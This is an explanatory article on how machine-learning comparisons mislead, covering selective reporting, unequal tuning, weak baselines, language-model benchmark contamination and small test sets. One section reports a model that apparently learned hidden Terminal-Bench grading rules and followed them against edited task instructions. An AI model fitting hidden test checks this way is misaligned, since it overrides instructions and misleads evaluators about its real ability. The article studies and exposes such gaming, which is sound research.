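
Four methods are too few to show how often published leads disappear. Even if each method were equally likely to rise or fall in a new comparison, there would be a 5/16, or 31%, chance that at least three of the four fell. These methods also had little room to rise, because each had done well in its own paper. They are not typical either, because the team could only use papers with complete, working code, which most of the papers they looked at did not have.

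### Choosing the data and the scoring rule

Selective reporting can make a new method look better than an equally good rival. Suppose two methods perform equally well on average, but the difference between their scores varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a researcher compares them on ten datasets and reports only the five that most favour the new method, it will appear to lead by about 1.5 points on average. Repeating the reported experiments would not reveal the selection, because each reported number is correct.

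The scoring offers similar freedom. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients will survive. They varied four choices, each time among options that a researcher could defend:

- **Datasets:** all 18, or only those with a high or low value of one characteristic, such as the number of patients (9 options).
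- **Score:** the integrated Brier score, which measures how accurate the predicted survival probabilities are, or the C-index, which measures only whether the method puts patients in the right order of risk (2 options).
- **Failed runs:** four ways to fill in a score when a method crashes.
- **Summary:** the mean score, the median score, the mean rank or the number of datasets won (4 options).

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings of the same methods. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others came second. Even the remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, which makes the same prediction for every patient, came third in some rankings. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once.

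A researcher who tried all 288 combinations would be cheating on purpose, so Nießl and colleagues also imitated one who changes one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps a favoured method. This was enough for eight of the 13 methods to reach their best rank from any combination, and all but two methods needed at most two changes. The choice of datasets and score mattered most, while the treatment of failed runs, which many papers don't report, usually mattered least.

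The rankings were not arbitrary, though. A method that uses only clinical information, without molecular data, came first or second in about half of the combinations. Readers would learn much less from a single combination than from all 288, which show that this method is a safe choice.

Researchers have less freedom on a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, but then the choices of the benchmark's makers help decide which model wins. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. Most of the models never won, so the choice of tasks mainly rearranged the top places, which are the ones researchers compete for.

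On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long sequences, the model with the best overall score came first on none of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. Leaving out a single task could also put another model first. On a collection of 46 Atari games, the mean and median scores ranked the methods differently, because the mean depends heavily on a few games in which programs score far higher than people.

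### The same tuning for old and new methods

Inventors can also favour their method by tuning it more thoroughly than its rivals, even if the datasets and the score are fixed. In three well-known studies, researchers reran published comparisons and tuned the old methods as carefully as the new ones.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used a large automatic search to tune several networks that predict the next word of a text. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, set new records on two standard benchmarks, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, beating newer architectures that had been reported to outperform it.

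*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently outperformed a version from the original 2014 paper. In metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, researchers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) repeated the comparison under equal conditions and found only marginal improvements.

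Despite these results, the new methods could still be useful if they are easier to tune or faster to train, but the papers had mostly presented them as more accurate. The problem showed up in reruns on familiar benchmarks, so finding it did not require new datasets.

Poor tuning can distort a comparison even if its authors have no method of their own to promote. TabZilla is a published comparison of many existing methods on tabular data, such as spreadsheets of patients or customers. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reran two of TabZilla's methods on a selection of 36 datasets. The two were XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, and a plain neural network. TabZilla's makers had tried at most 30 settings per method under tight time limits. Tschalzev's team tried 100 and added the new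 results to the published ones. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better.

| Tuning | XGBoost | Plain neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Published TabZilla results | 5.56 | 10.79 |
| 100 settings, one validation set | 4.13 | 6.09 |
| 100 settings, five-fold cross-validation | 1.77 | 2.10 |

In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the training data into five parts and train five models, checking each on a different held-out part. This is a more reliable way to choose settings than using a single small validation set. With this procedure, the plain network outperformed all 18 methods in the published ranking, several of them much more elaborate. The comparison somewhat favors the plain network because the other methods were not retuned. Its final predictions were also averages over five models, so part of the gain comes from combining models rather than from better settings.

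Tschalzev and colleagues list five later papers that compared their own methods only with TabZilla's published scores, which were weak enough that a properly tuned older method could beat them. TabZilla's explanation of when neural networks beat trees also failed. Across the 36 datasets, the correlation between the networks' relative performance and the size of a dataset relative to its number of columns fell from 0.73 in the published results to −0.02 after better tuning.

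Problems in the data caused further errors. In another popular collection of tables, Tschalzev's team found three more datasets, beyond those already known, with columns that gave away the answer. Removing such columns lowered every method's score and often changed their ranking. On some other datasets, simple preparation steps, such as adding the time between two dates as a column, shrank large differences between methods. A public repository can offer hundreds of datasets that no inventor has tuned a method for, but the quality of a comparison on them depends on how well they are prepared.

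### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

A baseline is the established method that a new one has to beat. It doesn't have to be a machine learning method, and if the new method's inventors come from another field, they may not know how to get the best performance from the baseline. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow. Researchers train such networks because standard numerical solvers can be slow.

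A standard solver divides space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer, so speed comparisons are of little use unless both methods are equally accurate. Many papers used a solver with a fine grid to produce training data, trained a less accurate network, and then reported how much faster the network was than the fine-grid solver. The solver itself would also have been many times faster on a coarser grid. Other papers compared the network with a solver that experts would not have chosen for the equation.

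McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver. In 60 of them (79%), the baseline was weak for at least one of these reasons. Two more comparisons were doubtful, and 14 seemed fair. The fair ones tended to report smaller gains.

They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline beat the network in seven cases, and in the other three the network still won, but by a smaller margin. The table shows half of the cases.

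| Equation | Published claim for the network | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| The same equation, another network | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Advection in one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation in one dimension | 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns to compute | 2 to 4 times fewer |
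| Poisson's equation in two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the first case, the published baseline used a grid of 64 by 64 points, while the stronger baseline used a different kind of solver with only 7 by 7 cells. McGreivy and Hakim favoured highly cited work on simple problems when they chose the ten articles, so seven out of ten is not an estimate of the proportion among all 76. They also specialise in such equations, and a typical user might get less out of a standard solver than they did.

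They also found evidence of selective reporting. Physics-informed neural networks, another approach to the same equations, are known to be much slower than standard solvers. In a random sample of 60 articles that used them on fluid equations, only five mentioned their speed relative to standard solvers in the abstract, whereas 61 of the 76 articles that claimed an advantage mentioned relative speed there. Authors evidently leave speed out when it doesn't favour their method, which makes the published record look better than the typical result.

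### Copied scores in relational learning

The same problems persist in relational learning, a newer field that makes predictions from databases with several linked tables, such as customers, orders and products. In *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026) report that researchers commonly copy their rivals' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, and admit doing so themselves.

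Two popular methods, RelGNN and RelGT, build on an older type of network. Their inventors tuned them for each task but compared them with published scores for the older network, which nobody had tuned for each task. The settings released with RelGNN imply a search space of more than 25,000 combinations. The inventors could have run the same search on the older network.

Copied scores may not come from the same test. In a set of tasks on Formula 1 racing, the standard rules hide everything that happened after a fixed date. Some methods, however, could use all results up to the date of each prediction, which gave them years of extra information. Without it, one such model lost more than ten points on the two classification tasks, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In another benchmark, a bug gave a tree-based baseline only blank values at test time. The baseline scored 50%,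 and that figure was published as its result.

Hayler's team built RelArena-α to rerun the methods on the same 21 tasks with a shared tuning procedure. Tuning improved RelGNN considerably and the older network less, so comparing a tuned RelGNN with an untuned rival would have exaggerated RelGNN's lead. Both RelGNN and RelGT also did worse on four of the 21 tasks than a rule that predicts one constant for each entity, such as a customer or driver, from that entity's past.

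TabPFN-Rel came first among the methods that followed the shared procedure. RT-PluRel, which has its own tuning procedure, predicted better but took at least five times as long on average, not counting data preparation. Prior Labs, the company that made TabPFN-Rel, also led the development of RelArena-α, so the comparison is not neutral. Hayler and colleagues declare this conflict of interest and published the code so that others can check their choices. They also note that tuning is still only approximately equal, because running times vary widely between methods.

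### Whose skill a comparison measures

Inventors can reply that they know their own method best, and that if it does worse when someone else tests it, that person may have used it badly. Nießl and colleagues were not experts in any of the four methods in their 2022 experiment, and they acknowledge that better settings might have helped the three that did worse.

The reply is a good reason to distrust a neutral study that runs every method with default settings. But it is an equally good reason to distrust the inventors' own paper, in which experts run one method and relative beginners run its rivals. A blind contest avoids this imbalance. The organisers of an ordinary comparison can reduce it by inviting every method's inventors to be co-authors or to check the settings.

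Most users are not experts, however, so a method's performance when non-experts use it matters more to them. A method that only its inventors can tune will disappoint these users, even if it did well in the first paper. Nießl's team recommends that inventors publish clear rules for choosing settings or build the tuning into the program, so that the method depends less on the user's skill.

Lange and colleagues conclude that readers should treat the first evaluation of a method as provisional, even if the inventors worked carefully. Such an evaluation is exploratory research, which suggests hypotheses. Confirming them takes a later study with hypotheses and a plan fixed in advance, enough datasets, and authors who do not favour any of the methods. The inventors can hardly meet these conditions in their first paper, because they have no earlier evidence on which to base a plan, have a stake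 in the result, and may have used the same data to develop the method.

Nießl and colleagues suggest that inventors can make a first evaluation more informative by adding a comparison that other people designed. Once the method is finished, the inventors would run it through the published code of an earlier study, with the same datasets, rival methods and scores. This prevents them from choosing a favourable test, as long as they do not change the method after seeing the result.

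Neutral researchers rarely check a new method's results. Only nine of the 115 articles that Lange and colleagues surveyed covered only existing methods. A method's second evaluation is therefore likely to come from a paper that promotes a newer rival, and that paper's authors have little reason to tune the older method well.

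## Language models on published and on newly written questions

Contamination is harder to rule out for language models than for image classifiers, whose training data anyone can inspect. Companies train language models on much of the web, including many benchmarks and their answers. Few reveal their training data, so outsiders usually cannot check whether a model has memorised a test set. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information from Kaggle's standard test datasets.

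Memorising the answers can raise a model's score far more than slowly tuning it to a reused test set. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, trained tiny models on the test sets of nine of the ten benchmarks in HELM Lite. One with 69 million parameters scored 88.5% on MMLU, while the best model on the public leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. The tiny model scored 0%, worse than guessing, on OpenBookQA, the benchmark they had left out.

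Developers can also train for a benchmark's type of task without using its questions. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for models that work at a computer's command line. The developers compared each task with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact copies, near-duplicates and paraphrases. Such a check can keep test questions out of the training data, but the model still practises similar tasks. Newly written questions of the same type can expose memorised answers, but this practice helps with the new questions too.

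### A newly written match for GSM8K

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of school arithmetic problems, such as how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote a matching set called GSM1k, following the example of the rebuilt ImageNet test set. They matched the difficulty as follows:

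1. They estimated the difficulty of the GSM8K problems from the number of calculations in each solution.
2. They asked human writers for new problems with a given number of steps, in the same proportions as in GSM8K, and showed them three examples of that difficulty. No language model helped.
3. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. After a final quality check, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained.
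4. Models find large numbers harder, so the team removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. This left 1,205.

People could hardly tell the two sets apart. When 19 annotators looked for the one new problem among five, they found it 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 other annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder. The team also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K, and found little difference between their results on the two sets. But both models are so weak at such problems that a difference would have been hard to see.

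Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, as did the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families to a lesser extent. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both sets, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new one. For a model with 70% accuracy, chance can move the difference by about 3.6 points either way, so a consistent drop across a family is better evidence than a drop in one model.

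Even the overfitted models could solve new problems, so their large drops don't mean that they had only memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

To test for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability that each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The exceptions suggest other causes as well. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, and this feedback may have carried information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models assigned the text a very high probability but lost little accuracy,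 and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers also trained on very similar problems or kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

### Base models that recite test questions

A more direct way to find leaked questions is to see whether a model can write them out. In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues tested four public base models this way on 20 benchmarks (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*). A base model has been trained to continue text but has not yet been trained further to act as an assistant.

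The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then made it keep writing after it answered. Base models normally continue with more questions in the same style. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often continued with the next questions of the test set, in order and with the correct answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced the misspelling "examble".

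A question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, with no differences except in spacing and capital letters. For programming problems, the reference answer was the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count. ERNIE leaked 96.3% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA, 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 73.8% of HumanEval but little else. The other two models leaked less than 10% of HumanEval and no complete question from OpenBookQA or GPQA.

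The rule can raise false alarms. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, a surgeon is better than her colleague, and the question is who gets the easier cases in one sentence and the harder cases in the other, so a model that sees one sentence can easily produce the other. The rule flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked for each of the four models, but Qin and colleagues do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage.

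They then recalculated every score with the leaked questions marked wrong, which moved ERNIE from first place to last. The last column below instead excludes the leaked questions and is calculated from the published scores and leak rates.

| Base model | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | about 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | about 80 |
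| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | about 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | about 78 |

ERNIE's fall to last place therefore depends on how the leaked questions are scored. Marking them all wrong is too harsh, because the model could have solved some without having seen them. This method also counts the WinoGrande matches, which account for about a third of the points that Hy3 and DeepSeek lose.

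Excluding only the questions flagged as leaked is too lenient, because the search misses many questions that were in a model's training data. HumanEval+, for example, uses the same problems as HumanEval with stricter tests. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems, but only 6.1% counted as leaked because the rule also required an exact copy of the reference solution. ERNIE's fair average is probably between 68.6 and 84, too wide a range to determine its rank.

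Individual benchmarks are more informative. On GPQA, ERNIE led the next-best models by 8 points. The published figures imply that it answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly but only 50% of the rest. The other models scored about 50% on the whole test. Unless the leaked questions were much easier than the rest, ERNIE's lead came from having seen them. On GSM8K the gap was smaller, with about 92% correct on the leaked questions and 86% on the rest.

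### Hidden rules and modified tasks

Test answers can also leak into a model during the later training that turns it into an assistant or agent. Qin and colleagues repeated Schaeffer and Räuker's experiment on Kimi K3.1 Pro using Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to grade command-line tasks automatically. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it included the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task didn't mention any.

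A model could partly guess such ranges from music textbooks, so this example is not conclusive. But an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the newer model still followed the hidden rule. This is stronger evidence, because a model that was only guessing would not be expected to override its instructions.

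The evidence from modified tasks is harder to interpret. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. In tests by Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have been fitted to the original tasks, but the modified tasks may also be harder. The comparison lacks a timed human test like the one for GSM1k and a model known to be unfamiliar with the original tasks, either of which could help separate these explanations.

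### Practice at the type of task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that comparisons between models can mislead when some have had more training than others on the kind of task being tested, even if no test question has leaked. They call such training "training on the test task" and do not consider it misconduct. A developer who knows that benchmarks use multiple-choice questions may reasonably include many such questions in the training data.

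Training on multiple-choice questions becomes a problem when researchers compare models that have had different amounts of it. Suppose model A has trained on thousands of these questions and scores 60%, while model B has trained on none and scores 52%. After both train on the same set of practice questions, A scores 62% and B scores 66%. A's original lead came from its earlier practice with the format. Testing both models on new multiple-choice questions would not have revealed this, because that practice would have helped A there too.

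As a remedy, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training every model on the same task data before testing it. On MMLU, newer models seemed to make better use of the computing power spent on their training than older ones. After this extra training, old and new models followed the same relation between computing power and accuracy. Part of the apparent progress had come from training newer models on more data relevant to the test. One family of models may seem better than another for the same reason.

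Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the adjustment also largely removed what researchers call emergence, in which a skill seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. This included cases that the choice of score could not explain. Smaller models had scored close to guessing on MMLU, but once the models had equal practice, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller size.

Researchers later proposed routinely giving models equal training before comparing them. Rankings from different language benchmarks often conflict, even when the benchmarks are meant to test similar skills, and the usual explanation is that models have different strengths. After equal training, the rankings agreed much more closely, so some of the conflict had come from differences in the models' earlier training. Models may also change rank on a new benchmark simply because some of them have already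 been trained on its format.

However, equal training requires training each model further, which companies do not always allow, and it cannot remove leaked answers that a model has already learned. It also measures how good a model could become at a task, while many users want to know how good it is without further training.

### Replacing the questions

Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. They want researchers to replace fixed benchmarks with a steady supply of new tasks, and suggest using contests like those on Kaggle, their own platform. They accept that this makes results harder to reproduce, because nobody can rerun an old test and trust the score.

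The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit organisation, renews its benchmark about once a year. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a model has to work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize publishes some of the tasks and withholds two other sets, one semi-private and one private. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set by sending the tasks to the servers of the companies, which have agreed not to store them. Only a few trusted parties can see the private set, which ARC Prize uses to decide a yearly contest.

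*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in the 2025 contest to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. This progress is unlikely to come from leaked answers, because the test set is private, but contestants may have designed their programs around this type of puzzle, since they could practise on the public tasks.

Leading models now score close to 100% on the first version, and most do worse on the second. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, from ARC Prize's *Results*.

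| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5 | 89.2 | 35.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.82 |

The lower scores on ARC-AGI-2 could mean that the older tasks had leaked or that the newer ones are harder. Human results do not show which. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version. For the second version, between 2 and 10 people tried each task, and at least two of them solved it. A task that only two of ten people solved would meet this standard, so the standard ensures that people can solve the tasks but not that the two versions are equally hard. GSM1k's timed comparison was a much better test of whether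 old and new questions were equally hard.

ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores. Models are more likely to have seen the public tasks, which should give them an advantage there. If that advantage shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. The comparison has to allow for differences in difficulty, because the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 but harder in ARC-AGI-3. It is also uninformative when models score near 100% on both sets.

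ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is even harder to compare with the earlier versions because it uses interactive games instead of puzzles. A model must explore each game to learn its rules and goal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are within about two points of each other on both earlier versions but 70 points apart on this one. Attributing the wider gap to leaked puzzles would need further evidence, because the games require other skills, such as planning and remembering what happened many moves ago.

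### The software around the model

A score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what information carries over between moves. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features designed by the model's developer, such as keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensing long histories.

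The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test because the harness discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI then ran the model with its reasoning retained and its history condensed, and reported the result in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. OpenAI argued that commercial developers adapt the harness to each model anyway. ARC Prize replied that its common setup makes comparisons fair.

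ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, with both harnesses. The rows differ in how much reasoning the model was set to do.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

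The model solved nearly everything with the Provider Adapter, even without extra reasoning, but its score varied by 45 points with the standard harness. The games and the model were the same, so its low scores with the standard harness cannot show that it was unable to work out the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an era of human-level AI based on the 99.9%, although ARC Prize published both figures on the day of the launch.

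In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, again with the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness. But in ARC Prize's list of results, GPT-6.2 leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72%. The list combines scores from both harnesses, so comparing two models requires checking which harness was used for each score.

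Adapting a harness to a model is different from adapting it to the test. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for particular games, and its features are also useful for other long tasks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that researchers working with Duke University tried a harness that did contain such strategies. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Testing on the secret games can expose this kind of fitting, but it doesn't establish whether a fair comparison should give every model the same harness or the one that suits it best.

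## What a new dataset cannot show, and how to design a fair comparison

Keeping data away from developers removes the advantage of long practice, but a comparison on such data can still give the wrong answer, partly because new test sets are often small. People have to collect and label them from scratch, and a small test set cannot show which of two good methods is better.

### How many examples a comparison needs

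Suppose researchers score two trained models on the same *n* examples. Each example gets a value of +1 if only the new model gets it right, −1 if only the old model does, and 0 otherwise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) derives δ, the average of these values, which is the difference in accuracy, and ψ, the average of their squares, which is the share of examples that exactly one model gets right. A single value therefore has a variance of ψ − δ², and the measured difference has a standard error of √((ψ − δ²)/*n*).

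If the models were equally good, δ would be zero and the standard error would be √(ψ/*n*). A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires a measured difference of more than 1.96·√(ψ/*n*). To clear this threshold 80% of the time, which statisticians call a power of 80%, the true difference has to exceed it by 0.84 standard errors:

δ = 1.96·√(ψ/*n*) + 0.84·√((ψ − δ²)/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives a formula that *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) credits to Connor, here with the usual two-sided threshold:

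*n* = ( 1.96·√ψ + 0.84·√(ψ − δ²) )² / δ²

If the models disagree on 10% of the examples, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 7,800 examples, and detecting half a point takes about 31,000.

Because δ² is tiny, the smallest detectable difference is close to 2.8·√(ψ/*n*). For *n* = 2,000 examples, the size of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, and ψ = 5% disagreement, it is 1.4 points. Many published improvements are smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the 1,725 test examples in the paraphrase benchmark MRPC were enough to reliably detect gains of 1.6 points or more. Papers that claimed a record on MRPC reported an average gain of 0.6 points.

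*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) used even smaller sets to compare ways of choosing which eight frames of a long video to show a model that answers questions about it. On the 200 questions Lin had used during development, one combination of selected frames and transcripts beat evenly spaced frames by 6.5 points. On all 900 questions, it led by 1.7 points. When Lin drew random sets of 200 questions from the full results, evenly spaced frames came out ahead in 35.8% of them. With 200 questions, the smallest reliably detectable difference was 8 to 10 points, but papers in this field report gains of 1 to 5 points.

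Benchmarks for AI agents can be even smaller. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that with 60 tasks, a real improvement on 5% of them would be statistically significant only 7.9% of the time.

Small test sets also exaggerate the differences they detect. Suppose the true lead is 0.5 points, again with 2,000 examples and 5% disagreement. The standard error is also 0.5 points, so a measured lead must be at least about one point, twice the true lead, to count as significant. About 17% of experiments reach that threshold.

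### How many datasets a comparison needs

More examples from one dataset make the result more certain for that dataset only. For a claim about unfamiliar datasets in general, each dataset is one observation. The simplest analysis is the sign test, which Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, describes as a way to compare two methods by counting wins. If the methods were equally good, each would win on any dataset with a probability of one half. The probability that either one wins on all eight of eight datasets is

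2 × 1/256 ≈ 0.008

and the probability that either one wins on at least seven is

2 × (8 + 1)/256 ≈ 0.07

A method that wins on seven of eight datasets is not significantly better at the 5% level. The exact p-value is 0.07, although Demšar's table of critical values lists seven wins in eight as significant. With five datasets, even winning on all of them gives a p-value of 0.06.

The test also misses many real differences. The last column of this table assumes that the new method truly wins on 75% of datasets of the relevant kind.

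| Datasets | Wins needed for the 5% level | Exact probability under equality | Chance of getting that many wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.008 | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 | 24% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 62% |
| 30 | 21 | 0.043 | 80% |

The ten or so datasets that Burzer and colleagues suggest for a reasonably stable ranking are thus too few to confirm a modest advantage by counting wins. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also uses the sizes of the differences. For seven wins in eight, the test gives a probability of 0.016 if the one loss is the smallest difference and 0.20 if it is the largest.

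Both tests require the datasets to be independent. AddNIST and MultNIST both consist of MNIST digits, so they are hardly two separate observations. Large collections have the same problem. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found 67 names that occurred more than once among 513 OpenML datasets, because the repository lists versions of the same data separately.

An average lead can also hide large variation. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, examined methods that identify which component caused a failure in an online service. They divided each benchmark into its separate applications and traffic scenarios, and compared each average lead with its standard deviation across those parts. Of the 15 leads larger than their standard deviation, 14 held in every part, while 6 of the 8 smaller leads reversed in at least one.

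The rule was much less useful for predicting results on unfamiliar data. Hu and colleagues left out one part of a benchmark, ranked the methods on the rest, and then compared neighbouring methods in the ranking on the missing part. The higher-ranked method did worse in 4 of the 19 cases where its lead exceeded the spread, and in 4 of the 17 cases where it did not. The benchmarks had only three or four parts each, probably too few to estimate a spread well.

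Choosing datasets carefully can partly make up for having few of them. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, selected time-series datasets by the properties of the data, without looking at any method's score. The ranking of methods on five datasets chosen this way had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on all 112. For recommender systems, however, careful selection was barely better than random.

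### New data differ in more than their novelty

Rankings may change on new data because of some difference unrelated to any flaw in the old data. Hu and colleagues compared two separately recorded releases of a benchmark that covered the same three applications. Six of 18 comparisons between methods reversed, and five of those six involved a method called BARO, whose accuracy on one application fell from 74% to 14%.

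The second release also recorded disk activity, so these two figures alone do not show that BARO had overfitted to the first release. BARO ranked the database's disk activity as the most likely cause in 77 of 90 cases, whatever the real fault was. The true cause was still among its top three candidates in 88% of cases.

Difficulty is harder to separate from novelty, because a dataset that is too easy or too hard changes the gaps between methods whether or not it is new. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, which leaves 13 errors on the 10,000 test digits. A method that corrected half of these and made no new errors would gain less than 0.07 points, and this difference of six or seven digits would barely be statistically significant. Two methods that tie on an easy new dataset may therefore differ considerably on a harder one.

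Models that score close to chance fall into an almost random order. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) compares 75 models on all of MMLU and on the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro, a harder version that leaves out questions most of eight language models answered correctly. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order on the kept questions, compared with 16 to 39 on random selections of the same size. But many of the models scored about 25% on the kept questions, which is what guessing achieves. Among the 35 that scored at least 30%, a threshold Li chose after seeing the results, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than on random selections.

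Wrong labels also make methods look more alike. Suppose a task has two classes and a random share *e* of the test labels is wrong. A model with a true accuracy of *a* then scores

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

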